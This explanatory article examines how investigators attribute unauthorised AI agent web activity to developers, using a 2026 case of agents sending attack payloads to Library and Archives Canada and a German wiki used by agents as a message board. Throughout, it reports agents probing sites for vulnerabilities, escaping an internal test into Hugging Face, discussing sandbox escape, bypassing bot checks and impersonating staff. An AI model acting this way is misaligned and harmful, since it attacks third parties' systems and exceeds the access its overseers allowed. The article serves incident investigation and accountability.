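# Naming a possible developer when reporting unattributed AI agent activity

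## What does it mean to name a possible developer?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, over many steps. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* similarly describes agents as relying on large language models to plan, decide and act on their own. In 2026 outside researchers began to find agents in the records of public websites, doing things the sites' owners had not permitted. Sometimes the records showed fairly clearly whose agents they were. In other cases the activity only resembled the earlier work of one well-known company, and the researchers had to decide whether to publish that company's name. A wrong decision either blames an innocent company or keeps a true lead from the public.

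Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab in San Francisco, faced this choice in September 2026. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), published on the 30th, describes 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, had captured the requests on 28 May and 9 June. Whoever sent them wanted data on Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 886 of the requests were ordinary queries. The other 13 carried attack payloads, input written to test the site for security holes. The attempts apparently failed.

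Transluce wrote that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", the developer of ChatGPT, but added in the same sentence that the tactics were "consistent with prior observed agent activity" from around the same time, which it had attributed to OpenAI. The tactics it listed were use of the Portuguese archive, aggressive collection of obscure and narrowly targeted information, and probing for vulnerabilities.

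According to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026), Transluce told the Canadian government on Monday 28 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a statement on Tuesday, and Transluce published on Wednesday. The centre said it knew of reports of suspected AI agent activity and had no indication of a compromise "at this time". Its parent agency added that public-facing government websites routinely receive requests of this sort, according to Riehl's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026).

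Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports OpenAI's reply. The company was "aware of reports of OpenAI models attempting to access publicly available information" on Canadian government websites, was reviewing the findings, and had given an initial briefing to the officials conducting Canada's own review. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the reports. It did not mention the attack payloads, and a company under this much scrutiny might brief officials whether or not it had found the traffic in its own logs. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* nevertheless told readers that OpenAI had acknowledged "being aware that its models attempted" to reach the information. This is an example of over-attribution, which means stating or implying a link to a developer more strongly than the evidence allows.

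The published facts do not establish which model produced the requests, who gave it the task, what instructions it had, or whether the 9 June requests came from the same source as those of 28 May.

Nobody had publicly settled these points by early December 2026. OpenAI and the Canadian government had neither confirmed nor denied a link, and Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, the lab's running list of its findings, showed no follow-up in November. This silence is poor evidence for or against a link. Reuters reported in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents and was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months. OpenAI generally withholds the names of those it notifies where they need protection, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies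 Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said on 15 October that affected organisations decide for themselves whether they want the public to know, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI could therefore have notified Library and Archives Canada without outsiders knowing.

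Canada announced an AI-assisted intrusion on 30 November, but it was a separate incident from the search for old divorce records. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), the foreign ministry discovered a breach in an online system for export permits on 25 November. The government did not identify the attackers, and nothing in the announcement indicates who searched for the divorce records.

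Outsiders were searching web archives because they could not see the developers' own records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models got out of an internal security test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers then found some 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's in the public edit history of a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* released the posts and invited others to analyse them. OpenAI had not announced the wiki activity. According to its account in SiliconANGLE, it had taken the posts for another case of misalignment (models behaving in ways their developer did not intend) that its research had already documented. Critics suspected that there was more to find. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also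 Happened*, credited OpenAI with better conduct inside the company but accused it of disclosing slowly and leaving much to the victims. Wikis, archives and link-checking services keep their own logs, which AI developers do not control and some of which are public. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released tens of thousands of records from one such service and encouraged others to keep looking. The follow-up disclosed the Canadian case a week later.

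### Developer, operator, harness and host

To "attribute" requests "to OpenAI" could mean several things, because a company can be involved with an agent in more than one way. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is whoever runs the agent and sets its task, who may also be the developer. The host is the company whose computers or network addresses the agent uses. The harness is the software that connects the model to the outside world and gives it instructions and tools. The operator may have written the harness or taken it from somebody else.

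Suppose that company A trains a model and sells access to it. Company B, which compiles family trees for customers, writes a harness that prompts A's model to keep trying until it has an answer. B runs the agent on servers rented from company C. When the agent cannot find a birth record by ordinary searching, it sends a county archive a handful of hostile requests. The archive's administrator finds C's network addresses in the log, and a specialist recognises A's model from the wording of the requests. Neither has identified B, although B chose the task, wrote the instruction to keep trying and was best placed to notice the agent's misbehaviour.

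Each of the three names is the correct answer to a different question. An engineer who wants to know whose model the agent used needs A, a lawyer who wants to know who sent the agent needs B, and an administrator who wants to stop the traffic tonight can start with C. The headline "A's agents attack county archive" would be accurate about the model, but most readers would think A had sent the agent.

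The model's developer isn't automatically to blame either. If A's model turns to hostile requests under almost any harness, A has a problem to fix in the model's training, but if it does so only when told never to give up, much of the fault is B's. The archive can't tell these two cases apart from its log.

The case is simpler when A tests its own model, because the developer is also the operator. This was true of the Hugging Face intrusion, and after a summer of such news many readers will assume it whenever they see a developer's name. But sometimes the developer and operator are different companies. OpenAI has described an incident that occurred while Irregular, an outside firm, was evaluating an OpenAI model. A configuration error gave the model access to the internet, and it appeared to exploit a basic weakness in someone's website. Irregular also reported related incidents from the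 same testing environment that involved other AI labs, so one operator's setup can cause incidents that are reported under several developers' names. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI connected these events to a third-party evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs.

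The harness is the easiest of these to overlook, because an outsider sees only its output. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) gives a harmless example. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of terminal tasks, so the newer model looked less capable. In Transluce's own runs, the newer model timed out in 49% of cases, compared with 29% for the older one, and the test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model scored 7 percentage points higher. Anyone who had only the overall scores would have blamed the model for an effect of the setup. An investigator who has an agent's requests, but not the instructions behind them, can make the same mistake about its conduct.

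### Activity, resemblance and attribution

Transluce's account of the Canadian case makes two claims and holds back from a third, and each of the three needs its own evidence.

The activity it reports is 899 requests on two dates, 13 of them with attack payloads. Anyone with access to the archive's captures can check this. The word "agents" is already an inference, since the captures show the requests but not what sent them, and government websites receive probing requests all the time. The inference is still reasonable, because an intruder looking for a way into a government network has little use for divorce records from 1905, whereas an agent trying to answer an obscure question might well request them 886 times and send attack payloads in 13 other requests.

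Transluce's sentence also reports a resemblance between two sets of records, which can exist even if the company named had nothing to do with the newer set. On its own, "consistent with" means only that the evidence does not rule OpenAI out. How much more it means depends on how often other developers' agents behave in the same way, and the sentence gives no figure for that. The activity that the Canadian requests resemble also varies in how strongly it is tied to OpenAI. Of the three hacking attempts in the report of 23 September, Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to directly link two to a group of agents that OpenAI had publicly confirmed as its own. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Australian incident that probably included one of those two. The third, the University of New Mexico attempt, had no such direct link.

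Attribution is the claim that a given developer or operator is behind the observed activity. The evidence must fit the company named and make the other candidates unlikely, and the claim should specify which role the company played. Transluce wrote of attributing the attempts "to OpenAI". The Canadian Press rephrased this as "OpenAI-powered agents", which would also cover an agent run by one of OpenAI's customers. The wording determines whether OpenAI is accused of sending the requests or of training a model that someone else used to send them.

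Public bodies draw the same distinctions, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has taken each course at different times. Its statement on the archive acknowledged reports of activity and named no company. In September 2023, during an attack that flooded Canadian government sites with traffic, the centre explained that it avoided mentioning the culprit because such attackers partly wanted publicity. According to Tech Newsday's *Canada cyber centre issues alert after government DDoS attacks*, the same alert noted that open-source reporting linked some of the activity to Russian state-sponsored groups. In its *Statement on People's Republic of China reconnaissance of Canadian systems*, the centre said outright that a state-sponsored group from China had scanned numerous Canadian domains over several months. That scanning was also low-level probing, so the centre does not reserve attribution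 for grave attacks.

What Transluce did was similar to the earlier 2023 alert. Hedged naming means naming a developer while saying that the link is not established, so the wording of the hedge matters a lot. Transluce's phrase "We do not confidently attribute" can mean that the lab attributes the requests to OpenAI with low confidence, or that it makes no attribution at all. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that some days earlier the lab had described other activity in the same investigation as "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", which is ambiguous in the same way. Journalists had to interpret the wording themselves. The summary line above Riehl's story called the Canadian requests "OpenAI-style attempts", which keeps the company's name but omits the doubt.

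Volunteers writing for Transluce used blunter wording within days. The lab's list describes two of their October findings as "Model and operator unknown", which distinguishes the model from its operator without accusing anyone. But a webmaster who reads such an entry and then finds similar requests in another site's logs does not know which company to ask.

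## What evidence ties an agent to a developer, and how strong is it?

An investigator who finds agent traffic in a web archive has a list of requests and must work out which company to ask about them. Analysts of cyberattacks have long had the same problem. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) divides it into layers: how the intruder worked, what the intruder was after, and who was responsible. Analysts compare several rival explanations and look for evidence that fits one better than the others. The layers matter for agents because an investigator can have good evidence about the model and none about the operator.

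The Canadian archive requests have at least four possible explanations. OpenAI may have run its own model, a customer may have run an OpenAI model, another developer's agent may have sent the requests, or a person may have sent them with an ordinary script. A clue is useful only if it is more likely under some of these explanations than others.

| Clue | What it can identify | Who else could produce it | Can someone fake it? |
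|---|---|---|---|
| Name or tag the agent uses | Model, sometimes operator | A confused model; a customer's harness | Very easily |
| Network address | Host, or a relay in between | Other users of the same host or relay | Hard to forge, easy to hide |
| Cloud host | Host only | Any of its customers | Anyone can rent a server there |
| Internal host name | Operator | A contractor on the same systems | Easily, once the name is public |
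| Task content | Whoever set the task | Anyone, if the task is public | Easily |
| Timing | Operator | Anyone active in the same weeks | Hard, if it tracks a private event |
| Shared tactics | Model and harness together | Other agents under similar limits | Easily |
| Writing style | Model | Models trained on its output | Fairly easily |
| Signature on requests | Operator of the service | Nobody without the private key | Only with a stolen key |
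| Confirmation from inside | Model, operator, harness and task | Nobody | The company can mislead or stay silent |

### Names, tags and internal host names

An agent identifies itself when it names its model or company in a statement, user name or tag. Such self-identification was correct in the best-known case of 2026, where OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had made the wiki posts that collusion.wiki released.

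A language model can't independently verify who trained it. The name it gives can come from its developer's training, the harness's instructions, or the many web pages where other chatbots introduce themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) examined 27 language models and found that about a quarter misrepresented their identity or origin. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the cause was hallucination, not one company reusing another's model. Their figure is a share of models, not of statements, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular log entry is wrong.

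If the true developer is missing from the investigator's list of suspects, an agent's self-identification may supply a name that nobody had considered. This is unlikely to help when the model misidentifies its developer, because it will probably give a famous name that is already on the list.

In the 2026 traffic to the US Department of Education that Cable and colleagues described on 30 September, more than 10,000 requests had a tag beginning with "oai". In the example they link to, the digits after those letters match a computer clock's reading from 17 seconds before the archive captured the page, so a program probably generated the tag. Ordinary identity confusion is therefore a less likely explanation for the tag than for a sentence such as "I am ChatGPT". But an agent or one of OpenAI's customers could have written the program. Many companies' models accept requests in the format that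 OpenAI introduced, and programmers often put "openai" in the names of software that uses that format. The tag is better evidence of some connection with OpenAI than of who ran the agent.

The tag also appeared on only about one in twenty of the more than 200,000 requests that agents sent the department that day. To attribute the rest, an investigator has to show that they came from the same source as the tagged ones.

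The more specific a label is, the fewer people are likely to have written it. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports that independent researcher Rowan Howard-Jones found the labels CHATGPTTEST1 and OAI_META_1312 among requests for United Nations trade statistics. OAI_META_1312 is the more specific of the two because few people outside OpenAI would have a reason to write it, while anyone trying out ChatGPT might use CHATGPTTEST1.

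Internal host names, the names a company gives to machines on its private network, can be even better evidence. If an agent's message contains the name of a machine that exists only inside company A, the agent probably ran there or had access to A's systems. Unlike most clues, this is evidence about the operator. An outsider usually can't verify such a name without asking the company, because companies don't publish lists of their machines.

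Labels and host names become weaker evidence once somebody publishes them. Anyone can now copy the wording of the wiki posts, so a similar label in traffic from November 2026 is weaker evidence than the same label in traffic from May. The Canadian requests date from before the release, when hardly anyone had heard of these agents and a hoaxer would have had little reason to imitate them.

### Addresses, hosts and signatures

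A website's log records the network address of each computer that contacts the site. The address is hard to forge because the website sends its reply there, but the computer may only have been relaying someone else's request. The Canadian requests went through the Portuguese web archive, so Library and Archives Canada presumably saw the web archive's address. The web archive's log might contain the sender's address or that of another relay.

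Even the sender's real address may identify only a cloud host, which rents computers to anybody. For example, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Google Cloud to host the test websites for their study of AI companies' web traffic, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, but Google had no part in designing the experiment.

Seiden and colleagues investigated which programs fetch web pages for which AI chatbots. Such a program normally identifies itself with a User-Agent, a line of text naming the software, but the line can contain any text. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks in the text. They filled the blanks differently for each visitor, counting every combination of User-Agent and network as a separate visitor. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months,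 they asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and looked for the planted details, or canary tokens, in the answers.

Eighteen of the 22 returned usable tokens, while DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid returned none. Ten of the 18 repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had received, and six repeated details served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to use many such disguises.

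The results show that the name on a request may not identify the model behind it. Brave's search crawler supplied pages to Claude, Venice and Vibe, which come from three different companies. Copilot and Duck.ai both use OpenAI's GPT, but the User-Agents on their requests named Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, so a webmaster who relied on them would not have connected either request to OpenAI's model.

IP addresses can help confirm that a visitor's name is genuine. Seiden and colleagues confirmed that visitors calling themselves Google's crawler came from Google's network. Brave doesn't publish its IP addresses, so the researchers searched for their own sites on Brave and found the tokens they had served to its crawler.

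A chatbot might also invent a detail that happens to match a token, so Seiden and colleagues ignored single matches. Each blank had at least 1,000 possible values, and they put the chance of two coincidental matches at about one in a million. But that is the chance for one particular visitor. Each site had about 592 visitors on average, so on the same assumptions the chance of two coincidental matches with any one of them is about one in 1,700, which is still small. An investigator who compares a set of requests with many companies' past activity needs to make the same correction, because each additional company makes an accidental match more likely.

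If the true source isn't among the candidates, a canary token test usually finds no match rather than matching the wrong company, because nobody else should know the planted details. The exception is a shared crawler, which can link one page visit to several chatbots. The method can't be used in most of the 2026 cases because the website's owner has to plant the tokens before the agent arrives, and the investigator has to be able to question the suspected system afterwards. Outsiders can't question a model that a company is running in an internal test.

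Cryptographic signatures guard against impersonation. Under Web Bot Auth, a company signs its agent's requests with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Any website can use the public key to check that a signature was made by someone with the private key. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the address of the key directory for OpenAI's browsing agent, so a site can tell genuine visits from impersonations.

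The same listing gives OpenAI as the operator and classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A valid signature therefore proves that a request came through OpenAI's service, but a customer may have set the task. A missing signature doesn't show that the agent belonged to somebody else, because a developer may sign the requests of its public product but not those of a model it is still training.

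### Tasks, timing and tactics

The information an agent seeks can reveal why someone was running it. Cable and colleagues matched the Education Department traffic to a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of difficult web searches that Google released for testing AI systems. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. Of the requests with the "oai" tag, 99.6% used the combination of year, measure and states that the question requires.

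This is good evidence that the agents were taking a test and had no instruction to hack anything, but poor evidence of which company set the test. Anyone can download a public benchmark and run any model on it. An investigator who relied on the task's origin would have accused Google, while the tag suggests OpenAI. Transluce's list has a similar case, in which agents used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert questions. The volunteers who found it could identify the exam but not the model or operator. A question that only one company had ever used would be far stronger evidence.

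Timing is stronger evidence when two sets of agents stop at once than when they are only active in the same weeks. According to collusion.wiki's reconstruction, OpenAI employees found out about the wiki posts and agent activity plummeted a day later, probably because the company stepped in. In their report of 23 September, Cable and colleagues describe thousands of requests on urlquery.net, a link-checking service, for many of the same data sources. Those requests collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. An unrelated operator would have had no reason to stop that day, and a copycat wouldn't have known to stop then.

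The Canadian requests have only the weaker kind of timing evidence. They came on 28 May and 9 June, both during the wiki activity of 24 May to 22 June. On 28 May agents also tried to hack Data USA, a public statistics site, and Cable and colleagues link that attempt to OpenAI's agents. The timing is suggestive, but the wiki activity lasted about a month, so the overlap could be a coincidence.

The Canadian comparison relies mostly on shared tactics, which are easy to overrate as evidence. An agent trying to answer a hard question with restricted web access has a limited number of options. It may look for an indirect route to the page, request large amounts of data, or test the site for weaknesses. Training that rewards correct answers could lead different companies' models to the same methods independently.

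Two sources give enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI's agents aren't the only ones that cheat or try to get around restrictions. A volunteer report on Transluce's list describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok agents trying to get past registration and bot checks at the EPA, the US environmental regulator, during benchmark runs. The report doesn't establish that any of them succeeded. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes an assessment of technical papers that Chinese labs released in 2026. Those papers show the labs' agents cheating and trying to break out of contained tests. Neither source reports how often each model does this.

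Distinctive tactics should be stronger evidence than common ones. Perhaps few agents would think to search a Portuguese web archive for Canadian divorces, so that search should be stronger evidence than a few hostile requests to a government website. But the archive is public, and any capable model could find it. Cable and colleagues used more than tactics to link two hacking attempts directly to OpenAI's agents. They were less confident about some requests from November 2025, which had sought the same data sources by simpler means.

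### Fingerprints and writing style

An investigator can measure resemblance instead of judging it by eye. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models work through the same 1,050 tasks in the same harness, answering questions on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. A script in the pages recorded and timed every click, scroll and key press. The researchers reduced each session to 41 measurements, such as the average pause between clicks. They then used half the tasks to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into known groups.

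They then had it identify the models behind sessions it had not seen. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of a model's sessions it found with how often its guesses were right, was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks. Random guessing would have scored about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The scores for identifying OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranged from 68% to 92%.

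These scores come from a closed set, in which the true model is always one of the 14 the classifier chooses from. If the true model were missing, the classifier would still choose one of the 14 and be wrong. An investigator who has confirmed records from only one developer's agents has a similar problem, because the newer activity could "match" those records even if another developer's agent produced it.

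Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could recognise its sessions as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier rates an unfamiliar session as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing at random would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, it scored 0.38 on one of the shopping tasks, which means that its sessions tended to look more familiar than those of models the classifier was trained on. An investigator could therefore mistake a very recognisable agent for another developer's because nobody had recorded it before.

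The harness is an even bigger problem. The researchers ran six of the models through a second harness. A classifier trained on sessions from either harness scored around 0.8 on new sessions from the same one, but between 0.10 and 0.21 on sessions from the other, where guessing would have scored about 0.17. Training on sessions from both brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81. So a match identifies a model and a harness together, and recordings of an OpenAI model in a public harness might be useless for recognising the same model inside OpenAI's private one.

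The average score fell to between 41% and 56% when the agents did different tasks on the same website, and to between 26% and 30% on a different website. The classifier also needed many recorded events, scoring 0.27 after ten and 0.72 after a hundred. Its most useful measurements were of timing. Random pauses made it less accurate, but it largely recovered when the researchers retrained it on sessions with such pauses, and it then relied more on what the agents did.

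Nobody can apply this method directly to the Canadian requests, because an archive's captures record the pages requested and the times, not the clicks and scrolls that the classifier used. But the study shows that a sound comparison would need recordings of several developers' models doing similar tasks in similar harnesses, and the option of answering "none of these".

The writing style of the messages an agent posts is also evidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite LLMmap, an earlier system that identified the model inside an application with over 95% accuracy across 42 model versions. LLMmap works by sending the application carefully chosen questions, whereas an investigator reading old wiki posts has only the text the agents wrote.

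There is little evidence that style can tie an agent to a developer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how good are slop vestigators* wonders whether OpenAI's Astra can recognise its own style in agent logs even after someone has changed the names and addresses, but this is speculation. If models can do this, they might help with attribution, but an investigator would first have to test them on logs from several developers and count the mistakes. Even then, style would at best identify the model, not whether OpenAI or a customer was running the agent. A second model could also rewrite the messages before anyone saw them.

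### Confirmation from inside the company

A developer can settle questions that outsiders cannot answer from their own logs, because it has records of the model's instructions, its reasoning and the person or program that started it. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best example. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises the investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. They concluded that the agents had broken in to find out about a check on their answers, though OpenAI never ran that check. Hugging Face could not have learned this motive from its own logs.

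The investigators took no payment, but they had agreed beforehand on seven questions to answer, and OpenAI could redact their account. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation was less independent than an outside audit with unrestricted access, but that matters little for attribution alone, because OpenAI had already accepted responsibility and a company has few reasons to admit to an intrusion it didn't commit.

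A denial is strong evidence if the company has searched the right records and let someone check the search, but much weaker if it comes from a press office a few hours after a journalist called. The wording also matters, because "We did not send these requests" does not rule out that a customer used the company's model to send them.

The record of past cases is also skewed toward developers that confirm incidents. Homeland Security Newswire notes that American labs have disclosed some incidents with no general legal duty to do so, while China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. OpenAI has confirmed several cases, so outsiders have far more examples of how its agents behave than they have for developers that keep quiet. New activity will tend to resemble OpenAI's partly because investigators have little else to compare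 it with, and the company that discloses most will attract the most suspicion.

### How the clues add up

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine clues of different strengths. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a clue is if the named developer is responsible than if that developer is not. A ratio of 1 means the clue is useless. When clues are independent, the investigator multiplies their ratios.

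Take the claim that an OpenAI model produced the Canadian requests. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an investigator gives the claim a 40% chance before considering the clues, perhaps because OpenAI's agents account for much of the known activity in those weeks. The odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. There are then three clues:

- The requests went through the Portuguese archive (ratio 2).
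- They collected obscure, narrowly targeted data aggressively (ratio 2).
- They included probes for vulnerabilities (ratio 1.5).

If these pieces of evidence are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. The odds rise from 2:3 to 12:3, or 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Many people would be comfortable publishing a name at that probability.

But the three clues probably aren't independent. One cause, an agent with a difficult search task and limited web access, could produce all of them. Once an investigator knows that the sender was such an agent, the second and third tactics are not very surprising, whoever trained the model. If the three together justify a single ratio of 2, the odds become 4:3 and the probability drops to 57%, because the same evidence is no longer counted three times.

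Now suppose that the requests had also contained a distinctive label that appeared in 20% of comparable activity from OpenAI's models and 1% of comparable activity from everyone else's. That ratio of 20 would raise the odds from 4:3 to 80:3, a probability of 96%, so one good label would be stronger evidence than the whole list of tactics. If confused models, customers' harnesses and hoaxers raised the 1% to 4%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the probability to 87%.

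The same arithmetic shows why similar tactics are weak evidence. Suppose 80% of OpenAI's agents would use a certain tactic when stuck on a task like this one. The ratio depends equally on how many of other developers' agents would use it under the same limits. If 40% would, the ratio is 2. If 70% would, it is only about 1.1, and three independent clues of that strength would raise the investigator's estimate from 40% to 50%. To measure these rates, an investigator could give several developers' agents the same tasks and restrictions and count how often each uses the tactic. The benchmark runs with MiniMax, GLM and Grok are a small start.

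The starting probability needs the same scrutiny. The 40% used above may well be too high if it reflects which companies disclose their incidents. An investigator who starts from 10% would reach only 18% after counting the tactics once, and 82% after adding the label with a ratio of 20.

Finally, these figures all concern whose model the agent used, not who ran the agent. Suppose that, given the label, there is a 96% chance that the agent used an OpenAI model and, if it did, a 70% chance that OpenAI rather than a customer was running it. The probability that OpenAI sent the requests is then 0.96 × 0.7, or about 67%. An investigator could reasonably write "probably an OpenAI model" on this evidence, but "OpenAI's agents did it" would have a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

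## How did investigators attribute agent activity in 2026?

Much of what outsiders attributed to OpenAI in September and October 2026 relies on one case, the German wiki. OpenAI confirmed a day after the report came out that the agents on the wiki were its own. Investigators then compared other traffic with this known sample and linked OpenAI to activity on dozens of other websites. OpenAI has publicly responded to few of those later attributions individually, so readers have to judge their reliability from the comparisons themselves.

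### The German wiki

Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, published collusion.wiki with three co-authors on 4 September. They had about 18,000 posts but no access to OpenAI's records.

The agents' names were the most obvious clue. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the number of distinct names at 3,700. That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because thousands of copies of one confused model would all make the same mistake. Confusion is a less likely explanation for a name like OAIResearchMar26, which looks like a label for a particular project.

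Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses. This makes it unlikely that the posts came from unrelated people around the world, so it is decent evidence of an activity cluster, a set of events that investigators judge to share one source. The figure does little to identify that source, because OpenAI and many other companies use Azure.

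The best evidence came from the wiki's public visitor log. The timeline on collusion.wiki shows OpenAI-related addresses first visiting on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but on 22 June they abruptly stopped, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited. This was an abandoned German programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade, and nobody published anything about it until ten weeks later. It's hard to think of a reason for so much interest in it unless OpenAI had found the agents there.

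The agents could still have belonged to a customer. OpenAI might have noticed them misbehaving, looked at the wiki and cut the customer off. The log is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI knew about the agents than that it was running them. The agents' tasks are slight evidence against the customer explanation. They were timed series of questions, usually five, with fixed waiting periods in between, which looks like training or testing, not work for a paying user. But outside firms also test OpenAI's models. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably deployed the agents internally, which was about as much as their evidence supported.

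The researchers were less careful in the title, "Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board", which presents the link to OpenAI as fact. The first sentence under it describes the agents as "self-identifying as from OpenAI", and a later heading reads "These appear to be internal OpenAI agents". The description that accompanies shared links to the page ends with "OpenAI noticed and said nothing", but in the report the researchers wrote that they *believed* OpenAI had discovered the message board. People who saw only the link on social media therefore saw both inferences stated as fact.

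OpenAI first said that it had not had a chance to review the report and so could not meaningfully respond. But Xinhua also reports that the company said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would therefore not have been in its report on that incident. OpenAI could hardly have known this if it did not recognise the activity. On 5 September OpenAI said that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

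By then OpenAI could hardly deny it. Nolan recounts that Reuters had published comments from unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about the agents for weeks, and that the company confirmed the incident only after that story. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when it received the report.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but did not disclose in its statement when it had found out. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. The public argument was therefore about disclosure, and nobody seriously contested the attribution.

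The researchers also wrote that the wiki agents were probably a different swarm (investigators' word for many agents that coordinate) from the one that attacked Hugging Face, even though both appeared to be OpenAI's and were active within a few weeks of each other. The reason, according to Fortune (2026), is that the wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off it. OpenAI's statement that the two were unrelated agrees with this. Two sets of agents can therefore have separate sources even when they share a developer and an operator and have similar habits. An investigator who merges them may name the right company but will describe the events incorrectly.

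### From one wiki to dozens of websites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing further sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he gave the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases they contained. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation.

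*OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, from Tom's Hardware, gives different totals from other searchers. Andrew Yoon of the California nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites, Von Arx's group has credible evidence for 23, and Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, counted at least 10. These sites presumably overlap, and each searcher decided alone what to count, so the totals shouldn't be added together or read as estimates of the same quantity.

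Investigators linked the sites through identical strings of data, matching or similar user names, timestamps, and the same obscure research questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some of the activity also came from Azure addresses. An identical string is good evidence when it is long and unusual. Copying is unlikely because the posts date from May to July, before anything had been published to copy. The shared questions are weaker evidence, because several companies' agents could have looked for the same Iowa statistics to answer a question from a public test.

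These clues expand the cluster by linking posts on one site to posts on another, but none of them identifies a company. The posts are attributed to OpenAI only because the company had confirmed the original wiki. This method is reasonable, but it gets less reliable with each step. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new site's posts share a source with the confirmed wiki. If a second site is linked only to the first, also with a 90% chance, the probability that its posts come from OpenAI's agents is 81%, and for a third site linked only to the second, it is 73%. A volunteer who searches for phrases from the previous week's finds adds a step each time, and a list of URLs doesn't show how many steps led to each one.

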